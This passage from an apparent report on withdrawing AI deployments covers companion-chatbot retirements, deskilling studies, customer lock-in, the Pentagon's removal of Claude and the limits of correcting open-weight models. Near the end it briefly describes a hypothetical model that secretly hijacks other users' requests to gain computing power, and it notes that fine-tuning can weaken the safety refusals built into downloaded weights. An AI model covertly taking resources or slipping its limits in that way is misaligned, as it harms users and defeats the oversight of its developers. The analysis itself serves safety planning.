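| Withdrawal | Warning | What users could turn to |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | The earlier version after seven weeks, for older accounts |
| Three Claude 3 models, July 2025 | About two months | Newer Claude models |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | GPT-5.2 with adjustable warmth |
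| Open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI, November 2025 | About four weeks, with a shrinking daily limit | No open-ended chat on the service |

Advance notice gives people time to save conversations, try other models and end the relationship in their own way. One user in Lai's study wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to a chatbot named Hugh. Notice will not prevent mourning. Anthropic gave about two months' warning before it shut off three Claude 3 models, and around 200 people still attended a mock funeral in San Francisco, according to Platformer. The usual argument against long notice is that it keeps a dangerous model in use, and Platformer made an exception for catastrophic risks. It would be hard to argue that another month or two of GPT-4o was too dangerous, because OpenAI had already kept it for six months after the first removal.

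Keeping the old and new models available together for a time lets people compare them and move their work gradually. Naito recommends a short overlap. But an overlap without an end date may encourage people to hope the old model will stay. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions. Users who thought they could reverse the loss often kept trying to repair the companion, sometimes long after they had recognised that it was hurting them. Those who considered the loss final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. The cause could partly run the other way, since the most attached people may be the least willing to accept that a loss is final.

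The drawback of GPT-4o's return in August was that it gave attached users a reason to keep using the model and campaigning for it. They had seen that protest could bring it back, and Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used it when deciding when to retire it. If OpenAI had instead announced in August that GPT-4o would stay available alongside its replacement for six months, with a fixed end date, users would have had just as much time with the model and less uncertainty about its future.

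OpenAI's style settings, a form of compensation, let subscribers ask for a friendly tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This may satisfy people who mainly miss how GPT-4o sounded, but it is unlikely to help someone who believes that a companion existed only in that model. Keeping the model would not have guaranteed a stable companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, found that about 22% of discussions about models included reports that a companion's personality had drifted even though the version had not changed.

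Before closing open-ended chat to minors, Character.AI set a daily limit that shrank over time. A taper like this can in principle let habits weaken gradually, and the character can stay recognisable until the last day. Replika's users, by contrast, found that their companions suddenly behaved like strangers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues considered the ban on minors necessary but noted that several users called it "absolute hell". That reaction does not show whether an abrupt ban would have been worse, and nobody appears to have compared the two. A taper also prolongs exposure to whatever made the withdrawal necessary, so it is more suitable when a habit has become too strong than when a chatbot is encouraging someone to harm themselves.

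Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who chose to end a relationship with an AI companion usually reached more closure than those whose companion a company had changed or removed. Some of this difference is probably selection, because people tend to leave when they are ready. The researchers still propose that companion apps plan for an ending from the start. In one of their sketches, a cloud-shaped companion tells the user that their time together has a beginning and an end, and points out the social skills the user can take into friendships with people. No major companion platform had introduced a planned ending like this.

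OpenAI handled GPT-4o's withdrawal with less care. Wu reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5, and that in November a member of its technical staff posted that they hoped the model would die soon. OpenAI could easily have left out the eulogy. About 13% of the #keep4o posts that made a demand objected to how people portrayed GPT-4o's users or their relationships with it.

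## Skills and work routines that depend on AI

People can depend on an AI system at work without feeling any attachment to it. A programmer who has used a chatbot every day for a year may write code more slowly without it than they did before they started using it. In that case, switching the system off does not restore the programmer's earlier speed.

A fall in output during an AI outage doesn't necessarily mean that workers have lost skills or routines, because people slow down whenever they lose a useful tool. To show such a loss, researchers need to know how the workers performed before they adopted the AI, or how similar people who never used it perform.

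### Disrupted routines, lost skills and skills never learned

In the mildest form of dependence, losing the AI disrupts a routine. A translator who usually edits machine drafts can still translate without them, but has to plan the week differently. An office that set its deadlines and staffing by the speed of AI-assisted work has the same problem on a larger scale, and hiring takes longer than changing a schedule.

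Deskilling is the erosion of an ability someone already had. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* takes both terms from Berzin and Topol, along with mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes as sound practice. A deskilled worker may need only a refresher, but someone who never learned the skill has no earlier ability to recover.

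*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, describes some of the ways AI can erode skills. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. Another is cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to the machine.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 and restored access on April 28. It imposed the block after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Two research teams compared Italian programmers with those in other European countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

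*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the best-known result, a fall in output of about 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, but it did not hold up. The figure covered only one rare event, publishing a finished version of a program, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of doing this on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. Their total activity did not change significantly, and the effect disappeared over the next three business days.

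Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that version with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users over four working days on either side of the ban and found no significant change in overall output. After the ban, users closed about a third fewer issues (bug reports and change requests). But less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their work. One possible reason is that they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they found hard to spot.

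In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and reached a different conclusion. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and was still 8.5% below its earlier level over the four weeks after access returned. The 8.5% figure could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

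The teams therefore disagree even on whether beginners did better or worse without ChatGPT. They used different control countries and defined beginners differently. One team measured whether a user produced anything on a given day, while the other measured how much. The longer study is more informative about a four-week ban, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on either figure for beginners.

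Both results are harder to interpret because some people got around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban and subsided over the next three. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the brief fall in releases to time spent getting around the block. If so, part of the recovery in output came from people regaining access rather than adjusting to work without it.

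Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPN use affected their result by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN. The jump in VPN searches makes that assumption doubtful. Still, people who kept using ChatGPT would reduce the measured effect of the ban, so the true effect of losing access may be larger than 6.4%.

Neither study compares programmers' work during the ban with their work before ChatGPT, which was only four months old when the ban began. At most, the results show that the ban disrupted a routine. A similar ban today would probably disrupt more work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put Claude Code's share of the code changes on GitHub at about 4%, and Claude Code is only one programming agent.

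### Outages of a few hours

Outages also cause sudden loss, but for less time. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. According to Singapore Management University, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during these outages. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes separate research in which small investors' trades usually moved in line with AI-generated sentiment scores, but stopped doing so during outages.

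These are signs that many investors were using ChatGPT, but they don't show that investors had forgotten how to trade, since some may have waited for it to come back. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a study of Reddit discussions during an outage in December 2024, found emotional attachment mixed with practical reliance, so complaints during an outage are also a poor measure of lost skill.

### Doctors' detection rates before, with and after AI

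Medicine has better evidence because hospitals already record how well doctors perform. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results. The study compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

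But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, particularly if doctors tended to use the AI for certain kinds of patient. If the doctors did get worse, they may have become less watchful after getting used to software that pointed things out. Lack of practice was probably not the cause, since the number of unassisted procedures fell only from about 42 to 34 per doctor.

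*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors in Norway performed, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

For a skill, residue can be defined as performance after removal minus performance before adoption. A negative number means that people ended up worse than they started. The seven inexperienced doctors show why the calculation needs care:

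| Inexperienced doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | +4.4 points |
| Each doctor's share of procedures held constant | 31.9% | 38.8% | 30.1% | About −2 points |

The improvement in the first row disappears in the second, which gives each doctor the same weight in every phase. The first row suggests that the doctors learned from the AI and kept more than half of the improvement, but it is affected by how many procedures each doctor performed. Three doctors whose detection rates were below average from the start performed only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, so the others counted for more in the final figure.

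The small remaining drop isn't reliable either, because it depends heavily on those few procedures. Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means none) in their own statistical model, which accounts for differences between doctors. The confidence interval, 0.79 to 1.34, is consistent with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about seven. The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but there is no good evidence that they were better or worse after it was removed.

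In Norway, experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, and none of these differences was significant. This group is the fairer comparison with Poland, where all the doctors were experienced. The odds ratio was 0.93 in Norway (interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 0.69 in Poland (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a moderate loss of skill, but the Norwegian results are a reason to doubt that the loss is always as large as the Polish figures suggest.

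The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and one would normally expect trainees to improve in that time. A residue of zero could therefore hide some never-skilling. This is less likely because time since a doctor's first recorded procedure had no significant effect on detection in this trial, but the only way to be sure would be to compare the trainees with others who had never used the AI.

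### Students and programmers who learn with AI

Experiments on learning usually include a comparison group. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high-school students a plain GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version designed to protect their learning. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions.

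Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than classmates without AI while they had access, but 17% lower after they lost it. Because the researchers assigned access at random, this is much stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study provides. The protective version raised practice scores even more, by 127%, and Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to the plain chatbot's lack of guardrails.

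Knowledge at Wharton reported that the students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. This makes the loss harder to repair, since people who think they have learned something have little reason to practise it.

Some of the decline may be in effort rather than knowledge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip problems without penalty, so skipping measured their willingness to try. The AI group did worse and skipped more often. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a single session, so they had probably become used to getting answers without effort. That may wear off faster than a real loss of knowledge, but the experiment was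 too short to tell.

Programmers can also miss out on learning when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging, a skill programmers need to check AI-written code.

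During Italy's ChatGPT ban, programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, and Bonabi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had been helping them acquire skills. But they counted a language as acquired once someone had used it in a project, and with a chatbot's help, a person can publish a working program in a language they barely understand. AI may well encourage people to try more languages while leaving them with a weaker grasp of each.

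After an AI tool is removed, people may also continue to work differently, even when their performance returns to normal. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 university students through a week of creative tasks and surveyed them a month later. Those who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity when it was taken away, but their ideas remained more alike. The result is tentative because the study was small, but comparing only scores from before and after would not have revealed this similarity.

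### Whether lost skills matter and come back

The studies that found weaker skills do not show how long the weakness lasts. Most tested people soon after they had used the AI. An experienced doctor who has become less watchful could plausibly recover within weeks, while a student who never understood a topic would have to learn it from the beginning.

Even a temporary loss of skill can do permanent harm, however. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer. If a hospital's AI fails and its doctors need three months to regain their old detection rate, they will miss some adenomas in that time that they would once have found.

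People may not need some of these skills if AI is always available. A programmer, for example, may not need to remember a library's commands. This is often a good objection, but it assumes continuous access, which ends when a company reverses a deployment step. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. Ordinary faults interrupt access more often. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network-testing company Ookla counted six days in the first quarter of 2025 on which complaints about a major AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. A year later it counted 51, of which 39 were for Claude. Claude had received almost no complaints in early 2025, so part of its increase may reflect more users.

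The objection is also weaker for skills people need to supervise the AI. Someone who can no longer debug code needs help most when the AI's code is wrong. A company could reasonably let staff forget commands while making sure they can still find errors.

Measuring any of this will become harder as fewer people work without AI. METR ran into selection and compliance problems in its experiments on programmers' productivity, and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found a large gap between homework done with AI and exams taken without it, but could not attribute the gap to AI because exams also differ from homework in format, timing and stakes. An organisation that wants to know what it has lost therefore needs to test its staff before it adopts the AI.

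### Practice without AI

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The Polish doctors still performed hundreds of unassisted procedures after the software arrived, but their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the fall was real, they needed feedback on their unassisted work as well as practice. A hospital could provide this by reporting each doctor's detection rates with and without AI separately.

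How people use the AI also seems to affect how much they learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who learned more had asked the assistant follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked it only conceptual questions and written the code themselves, according to Anthropic. The engineers chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. Still, asking for an explanation takes little effort, and a developer can design a product to encourage the habit, as Bastani and colleagues did with their protective tutor.

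Employers could also rehearse a withdrawal of AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without chatbots, offers a useful format. Participants wrote down each prompt they had wanted to enter, how hard the task was, how stressed they felt and how they managed instead. At the end of the day they listed anything they had been unable to finish. A team that did this a few times a year would learn which tasks only take longer without AI and which nobody can do any more. It could then retrain people to do the latter while the AI was still running.

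## Partners and customers who have built on a model

In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make, a service for automating office tasks, warned customers that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Anthropic was retiring both models, a planned and permanent removal from its service. Make's customers had to find the affected workflows, choose a newer model and check that it could do the same job.

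A switching cost is the money, time or quality a customer loses by moving to another model. When it is high, customers may stay with a model they would no longer choose, which is called lock-in. The developer can also find it hard to withdraw the model, because doing so would break customers' products.

### What ties a product to one model

Switching a program to a different model may take one line of code, but the rest of the product is harder to change because people have adapted it to the old model.

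Programmers reword a prompt until a particular model answers it well, and another model may respond differently to the same words. They also write tests for the mistakes they have seen. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

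Some customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A customer who moves to another model must repeat that training. Microsoft retires fine-tuned models on a different schedule from the base models, so these customers have to track two retirement dates.

Agents may depend on a developer's tools as well as its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents. Customers had to move their agents to another OpenAI product even if the models those agents used were still available.

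Some customers need official approval to use a new model. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times (2026). A contract that commits the customer to minimum spending can also make switching more expensive.

### When a customer will move

A customer has a financial reason to move only if the gain exceeds the switching cost:

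g × T > S

Here g is the monthly gain from the new model, T is the number of months the customer expects to use it, and S is the switching cost.

Suppose a company runs a customer-support tool on model A, and switching to a rival's model B would save it $4,000 a month. The switch would cost $60,000: $40,000 to rewrite the prompts and tests, $15,000 to repeat the fine-tuning and $5,000 for a security review. The company would have to use B for more than 15 months to save more than it spent. If it expects to replace B after a year, it would save only $48,000, so it stays with A even though B costs less to run. Lock-in can therefore get stronger when models are replaced quickly, because companies have less time to recover the cost of each switch.

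Suppose the developer withdraws A. The tool earns the company $20,000 a month, so spending $60,000 to keep it is worthwhile. But if the move takes four months and the developer gives two months' notice, the tool will be out of service for two months and the company will lose another $40,000. Four months' notice would have prevented the $40,000 loss, but the company would still have had to spend the $60,000.

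### Why the developer is stuck too

When a developer retires a model, its customers have more reason to switch to a competitor. Suppose a company uses model A, and moving to the developer's newer model would cost $45,000, compared with $60,000 for a competitor's model B. While A is available, B must be worth over $60,000 more than A for the company to switch. Once A is retired, the company has to move anyway, so B only has to be worth over $15,000 more than the developer's newer model.

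O'Brien and colleagues warned that a shutdown could break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors. They added that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators might press the developer not to restrict a model that many people used for sensitive work. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn too soon for such pressure to build, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, by Wu's count, when OpenAI retired it.

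In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic said it retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex. The company has committed to preserving their weights, so it could in principle bring one back, but by then customers would already have moved their products to other models or lost them.

### GPT-4o's uneven retirement

GPT-4o disappeared at different times for different customers. Some used it through OpenAI, and others through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

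| Where customers used GPT-4o | Last date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | February 13 |
| OpenAI's API, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest | February 17 |
| Azure, standard deployments of the two oldest versions | March 31 |
| Custom GPTs of business, enterprise and education customers | April 3 |
| Azure, other types of deployment | October 1 |

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT to which an organisation has added its own instructions and files. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, paying organisations could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs for seven weeks after OpenAI removed it from ordinary conversations. This is consistent with customers being harder to cut off when they have built more on a model, although their contract terms may also have played a part.

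Developers who used chatgpt-4o-latest had a different problem. The name referred to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using, so the model could change. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring the latest improvements to a dated snapshot, a fixed copy that developers can keep using after newer versions appear. Wu found that OpenAI had never released a snapshot of the later version, and that the most recent one was still from November 2024. When chatgpt-4o-latest ended, these developers could either go back to an older GPT-4o or move to a newer model. Building on a dated snapshot avoids such surprises until the snapshot is retired, but the product misses newer improvements in the meantime.

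The different retirement dates also confused people. The day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, whether the retirement applied to Azure too, hoping to switch "before my prod goes down". The accepted answer was that Azure had its own schedule, and that the date there also depended on the type of deployment.

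Microsoft planned to start upgrading some standard deployments automatically on March 9. An automatic upgrade keeps a product running, but on a model its owner may never have tested. The owner may take weeks to notice slightly worse answers, whereas they would notice failed requests at once.

Developers who switched to a newer model could soon face another switch. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was encouraging developers to adopt GPT-5.1 for most new work. The company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 26 days after it removed GPT-4o, though developers could still use GPT-5.1 through the API. On May 8, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 from the API.

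### How much notice developers give

OpenAI told developers on June 2, 2026 that three names for its older image models would stop working on December 1, six months later. It first recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement, but during those six months it changed the recommendation to two versions of gpt-image-2.6. A customer who switched promptly may have had to decide whether to test its product again, while one who waited had to test only once. An email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, announced that a larger set of older models would be retired over three to six months, starting on July 23.

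Anthropic now promises less notice before retiring a model than it did in August 2025. In that month's version of *Model Deprecations*, it offered at least six months' notice for publicly released models, subject to a footnote, and said it would guarantee each new model's availability for at least a year from launch. By October, it was promising at least 60 days' notice, which is still the figure in the current version. Anthropic also tells customers of cloud platforms to look up the dates that apply to them instead of relying on an email.

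Sixty days is probably enough to change a simple chatbot. The company in the earlier example, which needs four months to move, would lose two months of service.

Researchers who studied older kinds of API recommend warning users before removal. Wu cites Yasmin and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that developers should first mark an API as deprecated, meaning due for removal, and suggest alternatives. In 2018, Brito and colleagues emphasised the need for deprecation messages to name the replacement. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. An ordinary API has a defined function, such as returning an exchange rate, and a customer can check whether the replacement returns the same number. But two language models can give different but acceptable answers to the same request, so the customer has to judge whether the new model's answers are good enough for its purpose.

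### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The US military's removal of Claude in 2026 gives some idea of how long a large customer needs to stop using a model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused on February 26. The next day, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hegseth set a six-month handover period, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

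Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Palantir, a defence software company, used it in Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and selecting targets. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple. But two people familiar with Maven told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that the system contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

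The deadline for removing Claude moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave everyone 180 days, until September 2, and on April 2 she restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that the Air Force issued its own order only on May 21. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors in a July 9 letter to remove Claude by September 1. Some had received earlier notice, but a contractor who first heard from that letter had 54 days. Contractors can therefore have much less time to comply than the Pentagon's original notice period suggests.

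Military contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software firms often build on one another's products, so a contractor could depend on Claude without knowing it. Hegseth initially forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. That was fairer to the contractors, but it meant they had to separate their military work from their other work.

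Many people put off moving away from a model they were due to lose. Some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to create workflows, which added to what they would eventually have to replace. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle. Subscribers who hoped to keep GPT-4o had also waited while its withdrawal seemed reversible.

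### What happened to the military's systems

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models by September 10. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported his statement that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

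The whole process took about seven months. Before the ban, sources quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) had expected the military to need three months or longer to regain a comparable tool on classified networks. OpenAI agreed to supply its models for those networks within hours of the ban, so finding another supplier accounted for little of the delay. Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months was too pessimistic for most systems, perhaps because the defence secretary, unlike an ordinary customer, can speed up approvals by ordering it.

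Accounts conflict on how much replacing Claude disrupted the military's work. In March, an official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large data sets, by hand in Excel. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael had argued for the ban. The March accounts came early in the process, from people who disliked the order. The military most likely lost some productivity for several months and then recovered much of it, but only a comparison of its work before and after the change could show how much.

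One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours of work on government systems. This is weak evidence that the replacement models were worse, because the official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, an unclassified military platform where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email.

The order also allowed exemptions so that a unit could keep Claude for mission-critical work if it had no viable alternative and submitted a plan for managing the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

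Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several. This makes it less dependent on any single developer, but switching still takes work because each workflow has to suit the model that runs it.

### When the power to correct counts as a risk

On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, along with wider measures against the company. The judge left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

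The appeals court's reasoning matters to any developer that wants to be able to correct a system in use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Michael had cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's safeguards and weights, and feared that the company might disable the military's software. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. It held that what mattered under the 2018 law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

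Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers may use its product. Seventeen former US officials later urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

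The case was about which uses a contract allows, not an emergency correction to a faulty model, but a developer needs the same technical control for both. If a government customer treats that control as a threat, developers will find it harder to sell a model while keeping the right to restrict it.

The majority also accepted the Pentagon's wish for "a clean break" instead of a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. The clean break still required much of that inquiry, because contractors had to find where they used Claude before they could remove it.

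### Contract clauses, fallbacks and priority lists

O'Brien and colleagues proposed several ways to make corrections less damaging to customers. Contracts could allow the developer to restrict the model in an emergency. Because contracts often guarantee that a service will be available for a certain share of the time, the researchers suggest exceptions for dangerous faults, so that a developer isn't pushed to restore an unsafe model early to avoid a penalty. They also recommend agreeing on refund terms before deployment, so that the cost does not discourage a necessary correction.

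Such a clause protects the developer from a claim for breach of contract, but the customer's product still stops. Customers may therefore prefer a supplier without one. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that a cautious company could fall behind its competitors, and called for industry standards and possibly regulation. If all suppliers used the same clause, customers could not avoid it by switching.

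A fallback system, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator, does more for the customer. In the earlier example, suppose that keeping the support tool ready to run on a second model costs $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. Without this fallback, an unannounced withdrawal would put the tool out of service for four months and cost $80,000 in lost earnings. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of such a withdrawal is above 22.5% a year. Many small businesses could reasonably decide against it. For an emergency service, where an interruption might lead to deaths, even a very small chance would justify the expense.

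A fallback must also be free of the fault that caused the withdrawal. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company shuts down a model that secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and checks earlier models before substituting them. A human fallback works only if people have kept the necessary skills. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than planning for its failure.

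The third proposal is a list of safety-critical customers, like the one that exempted emergency services from the hourly prompt limit in the earlier example. The developer would also contact these customers first and help them switch to a fallback. But a list can fail to preserve access during an attack. In another hypothetical case, a company cuts off everyone's access to its model, including listed customers', because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A developer may also not know who its most vulnerable users are, since many of them reach the model through a partner's product, so partners would have to report such uses before an incident.

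Parts of these proposals exist today, mostly for planned retirements. OpenAI automatically moves custom GPTs to the closest newer model, and Azure customers can choose whether to upgrade when a version expires. The Pentagon's exemptions resemble a priority list, but the Pentagon was the customer, and it ran the exemptions itself and created them only after ordering the removal.

Customers have less protection against a sudden withdrawal. Anthropic's 60-day notice period applies to retirements, so when the company had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a customer without a fallback had to wait until the model came back.

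## Releases, outputs and actions that cannot be called back

Unlike the customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5, a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the model whatever the developer decides, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Published weights, leaked conversations and agents' actions are all hard to reverse because a copy or an effect has reached people the developer does not control. Undoing it depends on whether those people can be found and will help. A single archive might delete thousands of pages on request, but nobody can list everyone who holds a copy of a freely downloadable file. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the first case is roughly R3 (hard to recover) and the second R4 (irreversible).

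### Why corrections do not reach downloaded weights

Usage caps, feature pauses and version rollbacks take effect on the developer's servers, so they don't affect someone who runs a copy of the model on their own computer. The developer can publish a better version, but each person with a copy has to choose to install it.

Only some safeguards come with downloaded weights. System prompts, output filters and account bans are separate from the weights, and whoever runs the copy can leave them out. Safety training changes the weights, so a fresh copy will still refuse many harmful requests, but its holder can weaken those refusals by fine-tuning it. Built-in safeguards therefore offer more protection against casual misuse than against someone with the skill and patience to retrain the model.

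European lawmakers seem to accept this limit. In 2026 they amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a developer's safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". Retraining a model to remove its refusals would probably count as one.

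### Google removes Gemma from one website

In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented criminal allegations against her and supplied links to fake news articles. On October 31, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model without installing it. According to VentureBeat, Google said that AI Studio was for developers, that other people had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it wanted to prevent confusion. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API.

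Senator Marsha Blackburn replied on November 21 in a letter quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained". She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That figure probably counts downloads rather than people, since one developer may download several versions, but even a small fraction of it would be too many copies to trace.

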